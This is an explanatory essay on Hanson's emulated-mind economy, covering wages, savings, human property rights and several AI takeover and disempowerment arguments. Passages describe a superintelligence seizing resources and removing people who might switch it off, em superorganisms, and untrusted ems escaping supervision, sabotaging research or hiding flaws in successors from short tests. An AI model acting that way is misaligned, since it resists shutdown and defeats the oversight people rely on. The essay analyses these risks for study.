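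In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that human habits are more useful than this argument implies. People who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities, and friendships help people work together. He points out that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the kind of person an em economy would copy, and doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's other interests would make him more productive.

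The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little private life, and to treat the copies as slaves. In another Econlib essay (2016), he argues that employers could make a few dozen copies, see how much they produce under threat of death, and then demand the same output from all the others. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. Caplan answers that this research covers workers who can quit, and cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly.

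Caplan is right that studies of free workers can't settle how slaves would perform, but a single weapons project is also poor evidence about office work in general. An employer with ems could test this by treating identical copies differently and comparing their output. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 that if torture or crude changes to the mind proved effective, someone would probably use them. Whether harsh treatment raises output matters enormously for the ems but less for human wages, which fall in either case.

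### What owners would live on

Besides their ability to work, people own houses, land, company shares and pensions, many of which would become more valuable in an economy full of cheap workers. Hanson therefore expected total wealth to rise as wages fell. A person whose savings were spread across the whole economy, including the firms that lend to ems, could lose her salary and still become richer.

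If the economy doubles ten times, it becomes 1,024 times as large. Savings that keep pace with it grow by the same factor:

- $1,000 becomes about $1 million.
- $10,000 becomes about $10 million.
- $100,000 becomes about $102 million.
- Nothing remains nothing.

These figures assume that the owner reinvests everything. If she spends a tenth of her wealth during each doubling, it grows about 357-fold instead, so $10,000 becomes $3.6 million, but her share of the economy falls by almost two thirds. Some things would also become more expensive as the economy grew. Factories can't make more beachfront land, so her $3.6 million might buy no more of it than the original $10,000 would have.

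The economy's growth rate determines how much a person needs in savings when her wages stop. Suppose her savings earn a return equal to that rate, and she spends $30,000 a year without reducing the original sum.

| The economy doubles every | Savings she needs |
|---|---|
| 16 years | $690,000 |
| 8 years | $350,000 |
| 18 months | $65,000 |
| month | $3,600 |

If the economy doubled every month and banks paid that return, almost anyone with a small bank balance could retire. Most people could not retire on their savings if doubling took eight years. Ordinary savers are therefore in danger if machines replace workers quickly but growth speeds up only a little.

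People who own no assets gain nothing from economic growth, however fast it is. *The Age of Em*, quoted in *Hanson's Predictions* on the site Bet On It, says that people without assets, charity, government transfers or a talent for theft "are likely to starve". They could still earn something from service jobs, such as waiting tables or nursing, if rich owners preferred humans to do them.

Supporting people who own nothing would cost little compared with the wealth around them. Suppose there are three owners, with $100,000 each, for every person who has nothing. After the owners' wealth doubles ten times, a single 1 percent tax on it would give that person about $3 million. Hanson adds that a tax on retired people can't discourage them from working, which removes one of the usual objections to redistribution.

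If the ems are taxed instead, the question is who counts as poor. Hanson suggested such a tax in 1994, but noted that it would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person. In his debate with Hughes, he listed other ways of counting. A clan with a billion copies might be very rich as a group. A human might earn more than any em and still be worse off relative to her needs, because human food and shelter cost more than an em's hardware. Hughes said that money should go from rich to poor, whatever they were made of, but admitted that he found the problem of the clans very troubling.

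### Retirement in *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* is mostly about ems, and biological humans appear in it mainly as pensioners who live far from the few hot, crowded cities where ems work. Robin Hanson says in an MIT IDE Q&A (*Q&A with Robin Hanson*) that all humans soon have to retire, but together they are rich and quickly get richer.

Humans' share of wealth shrinks even as total wealth grows. Hanson expects humans to choose worse investments than ems do, monitor them less closely and spend more of the income. Impatience alone could shrink their share, as in the example of the woman who spends a tenth of her wealth during each doubling of the economy.

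The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar. A typical em runs a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would experience a millennium or two in that time. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and almost 17 million-fold in two. In the same year or two, a human could lose her job, become a millionaire and reach the end of the period Hanson is willing to predict.

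In his Econlib review, Caplan objects to describing such people as "marginalized". In his later reply to Hanson, he asks whether anyone feels sorry for the main shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars themselves. Hanson answers that he used the word because many people in his audiences dislike the idea that humans would no longer be at the centre of events, even when they understand that humans would own most of the em world at first. The two economists hardly disagree about income here.

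They do disagree about growth. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. He argues that zoning rules, scarce resources and any job that ems did badly would slow growth, and that an economy that doubled every month would have to overcome such obstacles faster and faster. He puts the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if ems arrive. Hanson replies that similar obstacles delayed farming and industry without stopping them, and that a city or nation that removed them might quickly dominate the world.

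If Caplan is right about growth, human retirement looks much less comfortable. At twice today's growth rate, the economy would double in about eight years, and a person would need around $350,000 to retire instead of $3,600. How bad this would be depends on what limits growth. If factories couldn't make computers quickly, ems would stay scarce and human wages would take longer to fall. If computers were plentiful but land and building permits were scarce, wages could collapse while most people's savings grew slowly.

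Hanson and Caplan also tested the book on five pages chosen at random. Caplan judged 80 percent of the claims wrong, while Hanson counted 63 percent based on Caplan's own comments. On a page about humans, Caplan agreed that few could earn wages in competition with ems, but rejected the claim that humans' share of wealth would shrink. He thought humans would own the ems and the ems would own nothing, so humans would hold all the wealth however badly they managed it.

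In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson attributes half of the disagreements to Caplan's assumption that ems are like robots, and says that the most productive people he knows are not like robots. He gives two more reasons to doubt that slavery would be widespread. First, wages would be so low that an owner would gain little from it. In the lawyer example, an owner who paid only for the hardware would save $2,000 a year per em. Second, as he writes in *Caplan Debate Status*, the first scans would destroy the original brain. Volunteers who expected to wake up as ems would want assurances about how they would live, and without volunteers, someone would have to kill people to get a scan.

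The argument from low wages is weak, because saving $2,000 on a $10,000 cost is a large advantage in a competitive market. The argument about volunteers is stronger, at least for the first ems, but it depends on whether a promise made to the original still binds the copies' owners.

### Wages under designed AI

A designed AI that can do a person's job has much the same effect on wages as an em. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapts a standard model of growth to cover both:

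*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, such as factories and education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to its input. Hanson's main change is to count both human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them as labour.

While machines that can do human jobs cost more than people, nobody builds them. Ordinary computers make each human worker more valuable, so wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep building them until wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. From then on, if interest rates are steady, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years, so a salary of $60,000 at the start of this decline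 would fall to less than $1,900 in ten years.

After the changeover, output grows 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Over the ten years in which the salary falls to $1,900, savings that keep pace with the economy grow about 90-fold. Hanson calls these estimates conservative because in the model technology improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy grows.

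Rising wages today don't show that machines will never lower them. A more detailed version of the model ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over machines, and machines take over the jobs from the bottom of the list up. Wages can rise for a long time meanwhile, because a person in one job benefits when machines do the other jobs well. The later stages can be quick. If people's advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the list as in one a quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years. This assumes that output per person grows by 22 percent a year.

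The result changes if there is some work that people will only ever pay humans to do. Hanson considers a case in which this work keeps human labour's share of output at 5 percent, down from 25 percent. Wages fall by four fifths at the changeover, then rise with the economy, which doubles every 27 months. At the model's growth rates, wages return to their earlier level in about five and a half years and exceed it after that.

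This requires enough human-only work for everyone who wants it. Suppose a town has a hundred workers and its residents want only sixty human waiters, nurses and priests. The other forty have to compete with machines. They will offer to do the sixty jobs for slightly more than a machine costs, which lowers pay in those jobs too. So wages can collapse even though machines can't do everything. If the residents wanted 120 such workers, pay would stay high.

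*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* argues that wages could still rise or fall under full automation, which it defines as a state in which machines can make everything people like to consume for less than people currently earn for their part in making it. The outcome depends partly on how quickly different goods become cheaper. In Hanson's model, wages fall because computers become cheaper much faster than other goods. If machines made food and houses cheaper just as quickly, an hour's pay could buy as much as before, even if it were no more than the cost of a machine.

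People without savings would depend on one of these exceptions or on transfers. Inequality among people with savings could also keep growing. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, when capital and labour needed each other. If there were more hammers than workers to use them, hammers lost value and labour became more valuable. This effect no longer limits inequality once machines can do the workers' part.

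Small differences in thrift then compound. If two people start with equal savings, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of their wealth during each doubling, the first is about three times as rich as the second after ten doublings and nearly two hundred times as rich after fifty. Patel, introducing the essay, expects the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors to end up controlling the galaxies.

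Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), separates several questions that this conclusion combines: how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, whether some investors earn better returns, who ends up paying a tax on capital, and whether countries can coordinate. Coordination is the most obvious practical problem, since owners could move their machines to a country without the tax.

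### Where it matters that the workers are human-like

In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson separated the effects of any robot that people can copy cheaply from the effects specific to ems. He put both the collapse of wages and the growth of human savings in the first group. He called the fall in wages "a very robust prediction" and said that only draconian worldwide intervention could prevent it. Both accounts of machine intelligence therefore have much the same implications for people's income from work and from investments.

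How wealth is divided depends more on whether the workers are ems or designed AIs. Ems who legally own their wages can save, invest and slowly come to hold most of the capital, which is why the human share shrinks in *The Age of Em*. When a company owns a designed AI, it receives what the AI earns. Humans then keep all the wealth, but most of it may go to the few who own AI companies. In 1994, Hanson compared having loyal human-level AI to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and said there would then be hardly any point in working. People who owned no AI would also have no work, and would receive none of the income that AI earned.

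Wages could also fall further with designed AI than with ems, because designed AI can run on much less hardware than a whole brain needs, as it already does when it writes a memo for a few cents. It also doesn't have to agree to be copied, whereas an em will agree only if its copies' lives seem worth living.

The market selects for values only if the workers begin as people, as ems do. A few humans' attitudes then spread to billions of copies. The developers of a designed AI instead shape its attitudes through training, under commercial pressure from what customers buy.

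Caplan's ems would fall in between. If employers could find or make ems so docile that they wanted nothing for themselves and owned nothing, humans would keep all the wealth, just as they would with designed AI that remained their property. Caplan says the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated. That is true of how ems would live and how much of the world's wealth humans would keep, but much less true of human wages, which fall as long as copies are cheap and good at the job.

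## Whether humans would keep property and power

A retired human with a few thousand dollars in shares could become a millionaire in Hanson's em economy, but only if the ems keep paying her dividends. By then she would produce almost nothing they need, and the ems would greatly outnumber her and think much faster. Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether such an owner would be safe, and other writers have since had the same argument about designed AI.

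### The dispute of 2008

Hanson's case for safety dates from 1994, when he asked what would happen if short people decided to kill all the tall people. He says they don't do this because they know that blond people might be next, and then anyone, and because they live among tall people, who include some of their best friends. He concedes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves have rebelled. He therefore advises people to let ems live and work among them, and to lend to them and trade with them through ordinary institutions. He warns against banishing ems to space, taxing them especially heavily or owning them.

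In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson added that self-interest would discourage the powerful from "capricious devastation", as it always has. Shulman replied that self-interest protects a group only while its members are useful. A ruler who can trade with people or tax them has a reason not to harm them. If their labour is worth less than their upkeep, that reason disappears, and the ruler may gain more by using their land and materials for something else. Shulman thought most winners would begin by disarming other humans, and would kill only to stop them from developing similar abilities.

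The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* expresses the problem as a comparison. Someone strong enough to take a human's property gains by taking it if

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the human would produce with it

Cheap machine labour makes the right-hand side very small by comparison. The human's safety then depends on the cost of taking the property, including any fighting and damage to other owners' trust in the law.

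Hanson compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and said that war is "rare and increasingly so". He saw ems as another cheap way to produce things, which firms and nations would adopt for profit. James Miller answered that war is rare because it is seldom profitable. He cited the Yanomamö of Brazil, saying that more than a third of their men die in warfare. Shulman denied that he thought peace was impossible, but argued that a winner-take-all arms race requires either treaties with inspections or trust in the leader's motives.

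Yudkowsky thought it unrealistic that ems who were smarter, faster and more numerous than people would let people trade them as assets for more than a week. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience that week as about nineteen years. Hanson replied that he had not assumed ems would be slaves and that he would prefer them to be free. He had also written that his economic conclusions hardly depend on ems' legal status. But he argued that slaves rebel, so the safety of human owners would depend on whether ems were enslaved.

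### What the historical comparisons show

A decline in war is weak evidence that a group without an army is safe. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) lists 37 genocides and political mass murders from 1955 to 2001. Since the Second World War, such episodes have killed between 12 and 22 million civilians, more than all wars in the same period.

The timing of these killings fits Hanson's view better. Almost all of them happened during or just after a civil war, a revolution or the collapse of a government. Even then, only 35 of 126 such crises led to mass murder, and Harff calls mass murder by a democratic state very rare. People in stable states are therefore usually safe. But Hanson expected a sudden arrival of ems to increase the risk of military and social instability, and an economy in which wages collapsed within months might not stay stable.

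Harff's list also gives some evidence that people who watch one massacre have good reason to fear being next. Nine countries appear more than once and account for 19 of the 37 episodes. In Pakistan, the victims were Bengali nationalists in 1971 and Baluchi tribesmen from 1973. However, the fear of being next did not prevent the first massacre in these countries.

Shulman claimed that most genocides of the last hundred years involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. Harff's list of 37 episodes does not support that claim. In 25 of them, the killers chose their victims mainly for their political opposition, and some of the other victims, such as Mayan villagers in Guatemala, were poor. However, Harff doesn't record wealth, and the list begins too late to include the Holocaust or the killing of the Ottoman Armenians, which fit Shulman's description better.

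A mob that attacks a commercial minority may not be after its wealth. VoxEU's *Political and economic drivers of pogroms* reports that waves of anti-Jewish violence in the Russian Empire came only when crop failures coincided with political turmoil. The famine of 1891–92 did not cause a wave by itself. The violence was concentrated where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade, although there is no evidence that they were richer than Jews who traded in other goods. After a bad harvest, lenders usually forgave or postponed debts because they expected to do business with the same peasants the next year. When war or revolution made that doubtful, lenders could no longer afford to wait, and debtors who could not pay turned to violence.

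Hanson's retired humans would also be creditors, living partly on ems' loan repayments. If the Russian evidence is a guide, they would be safest while humans and ems both expected to keep doing business with each other. That expectation might not last once ems had their own savings to lend.

The best test of Hanson's advice to integrate comes from India. Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) compares towns that had been medieval trading ports with similar towns that had not. Muslims in the ports had access to Indian Ocean trade through pilgrimage routes, an advantage Hindus could not copy. Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, although they were poorer and more mixed. Jha concludes that lasting peace requires each group to offer something the other can neither copy nor seize, and a peaceful way to share the gains. Retired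 humans would not meet the first condition, because ems could seize their capital and copy their skills, so friendly contact alone might not protect them.

One of Jha's findings supports Hanson. The ports remained calmer two centuries after Europeans had broken the Muslims' trading advantage, because local organisations and habits of trust outlasted it. If humans build institutions while they are still useful to ems, those institutions might also outlast that usefulness. But an em running at a thousand times human speed would live through two centuries in about ten weeks.

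### Votes for copies

Integration also raises the question of who can vote. Shulman pointed out that ems would soon be a majority, so a democracy would have to deny them the vote or hand them power. Denying them the vote would make them the kind of separate class that Hanson warns about, but if they could vote, they could legally tax away what humans own. Even an equal division of wealth might be fatal to humans, because ems could live on much less.

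A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests giving each lineage one vote, however many copies it has, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves. But a court would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to count as a separate person, and billions of ems sharing a handful of votes might resent the arrangement.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

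The fear of being the next to lose their property can restrain people or ems only if there are many parties who are unsure of one another. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would instead favour large groups of related ems whose members are willing to die for the group.

Ems willing to be deleted would have an advantage in ordinary work. People are less productive when they are tired, distracted or bored, but a firm could save an em at its best moment, run a copy for one short task, delete it and start a fresh copy for the next. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The firm could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Ems who wanted to survive as individuals would object, but when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, those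 who don't object can outbid them for computers.

Shulman gives several reasons why a copy might agree to deletion:

- **Its view of survival.** Some people think that survival requires only continuity of memory and character. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies.
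- **Its loyalties.** A soldier may die for her country, and an em could do so knowing that other copies would continue her work and look after her family.
- **Its training.** An em who expects to split in two, and cares equally about both successors, has reason to make them care equally about each other.

The survey is weaker support than it looks, because deleting a copy destroys its latest memories, which the copies that split off earlier don't have. But, as with low pay, a few willing people would be enough to supply the market.

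Members of a superorganism, a group of emulation copies with shared aims, would not need to fear that if humans lost their property, they would lose theirs next. Copies of one loyal person could staff the army and police, and commanders could regularly replace them with fresh copies from a saved state before their loyalties changed. Rulers would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

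Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the attacker would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Individuals would dread a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could restore its lost members from backups, on new hardware built with captured resources. Any biological humans killed in the retaliation could not be restored this way.

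These risks depend on copies staying united, which Hanson doubted. Deleting copies often would keep them loyal but also erase what they had learned, so superorganisms might dominate routine work and policing but not everything else.

The same loyalty could help rival powers keep the peace. They could send out joint inspection teams of copies from each side, then restore the inspectors to an earlier state so they couldn't take secrets home. Shulman thinks such agreements could eventually unite the superorganisms into one world power, which might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Hanson's world of many competing ems could therefore be temporary.

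### Takeover by designed AI, and the reply from law

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known argument that designed AI would take over in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

1. Developers train an AI instead of writing its goals directly, so a superintelligence would probably want things nobody intended.
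2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch the AI off or build a rival.
3. A superintelligence would be able to defeat humanity.
4. It would therefore take the resources that people need to live, even if it felt no hatred towards them.

A review on the legal and security site Lawfare says the conclusion depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. For example, earlier AIs might help people control later ones, or cause a smaller disaster that leads governments to act.

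Hanson thinks people worry too much about what machines will want. In the blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares the future to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible person would look for friends, low prices and protection from robbery, and would care much less about the residents' opinions. Humans likewise need not share the machines' values if the machines get what they want by trading. He adds the condition that the machines must keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, so that robbing humans would weaken a law the machines need.

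guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, applies this reasoning to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth apart from federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. They would gain only about $3,000 per person, and everybody would wonder whose property was next.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from people. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a third AI that they both trust, so they wouldn't have to judge one another by how they treat humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, and they don't expect the human residents to obey those laws for long.

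Unlike hens and mice, humans would start out owning property under the same laws that AI companies use. Separating human claims from the rest could be difficult, but people have drawn such lines before. A shared law gives little protection to those whom the powerful don't count as members of their community. Colonists, for example, enforced property law among themselves while seizing land from the people who already lived there.

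Hanson's argument is strongest if there are many AIs of very different abilities. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it has a reason to oppose letting the strong rob the weak. A single dominant AI would have no such reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single dominant AI is plausible, but they describe the question as a "hard call".

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes giving AIs an early stake in the legal system by letting them make contracts, own property and sue. Its models suggest that under present law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other side does, even though conflict would leave both much worse off. With these rights, the two sides could make many small, profitable exchanges and would have more to lose by fighting. The proposal resembles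 Hanson's advice about ems. It also has the weakness Jha's work exposes, that trade protects humans only while they have something to sell.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI plots against them. People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

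AI could deprive humans of power through ordinary competition. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose customers to faster rivals run by AI, and states that relied on human soldiers would fall behind states that didn't. Elections might continue, but a government that drew its revenue from AI companies and kept order with automated police would lose little by ignoring voters.

Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI instead of by their citizens to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison is useful but inconclusive, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Existing institutions can therefore survive a change in who pays for the government, although Norway still needs its citizens to do almost everything else.

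Taxing machine owners to support everybody else would solve the income problem but could make the loss of power worse, because people who once paid for the government would depend on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture. In the past, ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If AIs can create and spread ideas without human believers, this limit no longer applies.

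Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today while their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks. Hanson considers a similar retirement acceptable, but Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer choose what the economy is for. In the absolute case, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, and suppliers stop serving customers who have so little to spend, which could end in human extinction.

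Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make things worse. People also organise and resist, and they may act on what they expect AI to do before it does it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this doesn't make the outcome certain. But a strike has no force once employers can do without the strikers, so effective resistance would have to start while people were still needed. It would also have to succeed in several competing countries.

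### A civilisation with nobody to enjoy it

Nick Bostrom fears that competition could eventually remove conscious experience as well as human power. Firms might replace parts of an em's mind with cheaper programs and buy other kinds of thinking as a service. Rivals would have to copy any change that raised output. *Superintelligence 18* describes the possible result as an advanced civilisation "with nobody there to benefit".

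This outcome requires competition that nobody can stop and consciousness to be a net disadvantage in the work. Nobody knows whether the second condition holds. Designed AI might produce the same result more directly, since its developers don't begin with a mind they know to be conscious. Shulman argues that a single world power could prevent this outcome by limiting competition, although it might impose terrible values of its own.

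Hanson asks people who dislike the future he describes to consider it from its inhabitants' point of view, as parents should before they disown a child. That is fair to ask about hard-working ems who enjoy their lives, but it doesn't address Bostrom's scenario, in which the inhabitants would have no point of view.

Bostrom also imagines humans surviving as poor "rentiers" who live on meagre savings and can't afford advanced medicine. *Superintelligence 18* considers such poverty unlikely if people own some capital, keep others from stealing it and don't have too many children.

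### The outcomes side by side

| Account and who holds it | Human survival | Human income | Political voice | Values of successors | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing ems (Hanson) | Likely | High, from investments, but a shrinking share | Marginal | Human at first, then selected for productivity | Ems are integrated and share human law |
| Em superorganisms (Shulman) | Up to the ruling groups | Up to the ruling groups | Only what those groups allow | Those of a few scanned people, unless competition changes them | Copies stay loyal and accept deletion |
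| Law-abiding designed AI (Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values*) | Likely | Comfortable, from property | Little | May differ greatly from ours | AIs use the same law among themselves |
| AI takeover (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Extinction | None | None | Probably nothing that people intended | Training gives AI the wrong goals, and the AI wins |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | At first, with possible extinction later | Possibly high, then at risk | Elections that change little | Drift away from human interests | Institutions stop needing people, and resistance fails |
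| Unconscious economy (Bostrom) | Uncertain | Possibly very low | Not specified | Possibly no experience at all | Unchecked competition, and consciousness that doesn't pay its way |

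## Whether it would be safer for emulations to come first

The AI takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear begins with a machine that has goals nobody intended, whereas an emulation would start out with the goals of the person it was copied from. Some people who worry about designed AI have therefore proposed speeding up brain emulation, so that the first powerful machine minds have human values. Others reply that the research would probably produce something more dangerous before it produced a faithful copy.

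### The case for copying people

Developers of designed AI have to decide which values a machine should have, express them in a form it can use, and get it to adopt them. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that anyone could spell out happiness or fairness for a machine. A faithful emulation wouldn't need this work because it would already have the original person's values, so an emulation of a compassionate person would also be compassionate.

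Eth expects mistakes with ems to be easier to notice and to survive. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. The first ems would be about as capable as humans, and none of the seven billion humans alive when Eth wrote had taken over the world. An em would also struggle to improve itself quickly, because the brain's design is messy. The comparison with seven billion humans is the weakest of these points, since no human could make thousands of loyal copies, as Shulman's superorganisms would.

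Emulation might also give more warning. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, points out that researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as worms before they can emulate people. But the warning would be short if the last thing needed were a breakthrough in neuroscience.

People could also choose whom to copy. Eth thinks that most people would rather upload somebody more ethical than themselves, and that the public would argue about the choice while the technology was new. A laboratory might copy a few careful and honest AI researchers, then have the copies work on making designed AI safe. The copies could also judge an AI's behaviour so that it learned human values from their feedback. Eth assumes that ems would run about a thousand times as fast as people, which would let them give far more feedback. It would be much cheaper to ask biological humans if ems ran at only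 five times human speed and cost $40,000 an hour, as the more recent estimates suggest.

### Disturbed copies and changed values

All of this requires an accurate copy of a human brain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Nick Bostrom wrote that a cruder technology would probably come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

Small chemical changes can alter how people think and learn, so an em with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone who had taken antidepressants for years, recognisable but with a changed personality. With larger errors, the em might be "effectively drunk or insane", according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

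It is unclear how much chemistry a scan must record. A contributor to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of an uploading project, guesses that at least dozens of kinds of membrane protein affect how a neuron processes signals. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of cell, and that cells of the same type behave in much the same way. If so, a scan might only need to identify each cell's type.

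Engineers could also use machine learning to fill in what they can't measure, by adjusting the unknown parts until the whole model performs well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this weakens the reason for trusting the emulation, since there are many more ways to make a model useful than to make it work as one person's brain did. The model might behave like the original person for thirty seconds and then drift, because it learned from experience in a way no human does.

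80,000 Hours suggests that ems could be easier to understand than other AI, because people have so much experience with human minds. The LessWrong essay disputes this, predicting that developers will have examined and tested language models far more thoroughly than ems. Engineers could record every internal state of an em or a language model, but they can't yet fully interpret such recordings. Experience with people would therefore be the main advantage of ems. It would help least when an em's circumstances were least like any person's, for example after it had met a hundred copies of itself.

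Even a perfect copy could change later. Eth concedes that employers in Hanson's competitive economy would select ems for profit, which would probably outweigh any early preference for ethical people. Deliberate enhancement is riskier still. Suppose a company makes random changes to an em's copies, keeps the one that scores best on an intelligence test, and repeats the process a thousand times. Nothing in this process preserves kindness. The company could check the em's character after each round, but a rival that skipped the checks would get ahead.

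Human values also include selfish and cruel ones, and an em with unusual power might become worse than the person it was copied from. 80,000 Hours warns that because ems wouldn't age, a group of them could enforce its values for a very long time, perhaps through a permanent dictatorship.

Making an em safe could also involve treating it badly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an em that a company builds in 2080 by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind hardly works. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and she can think coherently only after about another million years of trial and error. The company then secretly tests whether she is safe by putting her in virtual situations. Techniques such as confinement, surveillance and altering an AI's goals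 might be acceptable for an ordinary program, but Emma may well be conscious. Bradley and Saad conclude that nobody should build such minds until there is an ethical way to make them safe.

Emma also lacks the main attraction of emulation, because she is not a copy of a particular person. The generic human brain that Schons expects to come first would have the same problem, since nobody could vouch for its character from having known the original.

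### Using ems that nobody trusts

Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, assumes that the first productive ems will probably be poor copies, something like brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers have gradually altered to work better. A company or state that waited for stable and humane ems might lose an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't, and somebody becomes more likely to release the bad ones as the wait grows longer.

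Shulman proposes shortening the wait by having the untrusted ems do the research needed to make better ems. With a hundred times the necessary hardware, trusted ems could do a human team's work a hundred times as fast. Untrusted ems would work more slowly, because humans would have to supervise them to keep them from escaping or sabotaging the project.

Supervision limits how much time ems would save. If a team of people would need ten years to do the research, ems that work a hundred times as fast would need about five weeks, plus however long the supervisors take.

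| Time to supervise the work, as a share of the time people would need to do it | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks | 100 times |
| 1 percent | 10 weeks | 50 times |
| 5 percent | 7 months | 17 times |
| 20 percent | 2 years | 5 times |

Shulman is right that large speed-ups are possible under supervision, but only if checking the work is much quicker than doing it. That may be true of faster simulation software, which engineers can compare with the old version. A quick check is less likely to settle the most important question, which is whether a new emulation will still be humane after a year. A hostile emulation could also hide a flaw in its successors that no short test would reveal.

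### Brain-inspired AI and a second transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt that speeding up emulation would make people safer, even if ems themselves were fairly safe.

One risk of pursuing emulation is that scientists might learn enough about how brains work to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some features of the brain without copying a particular person's. Bostrom considers this the least safe of the three routes. It would be as messy as a brain, so its makers would have trouble giving it particular values, and unlike an emulation, it wouldn't inherit a person's compassion.

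The other reason is that ems would not end the danger from designed AI. A mind free of the brain's limits can probably become more powerful than any em, so somebody would eventually build one. Humanity would then have to survive two transitions, first to ems and then to designed AI. If designed AI came first and went well, there would be only one.

Eth accepts Bostrom's ranking of brain-inspired AI as the least safe but puts emulation at the top.

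| Route | How people would build it | Where its values come from | How easily people could change its values | Eth's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed AI | Invent algorithms that produce intelligence | People have to supply them | Most easily | Middle |
| Brain-inspired AI | Borrow key features of the human brain | People have to supply them | With more difficulty | Least safe |
| Emulation | Scan and run one person's brain | The person | With difficulty, but it starts with human values | Safest |

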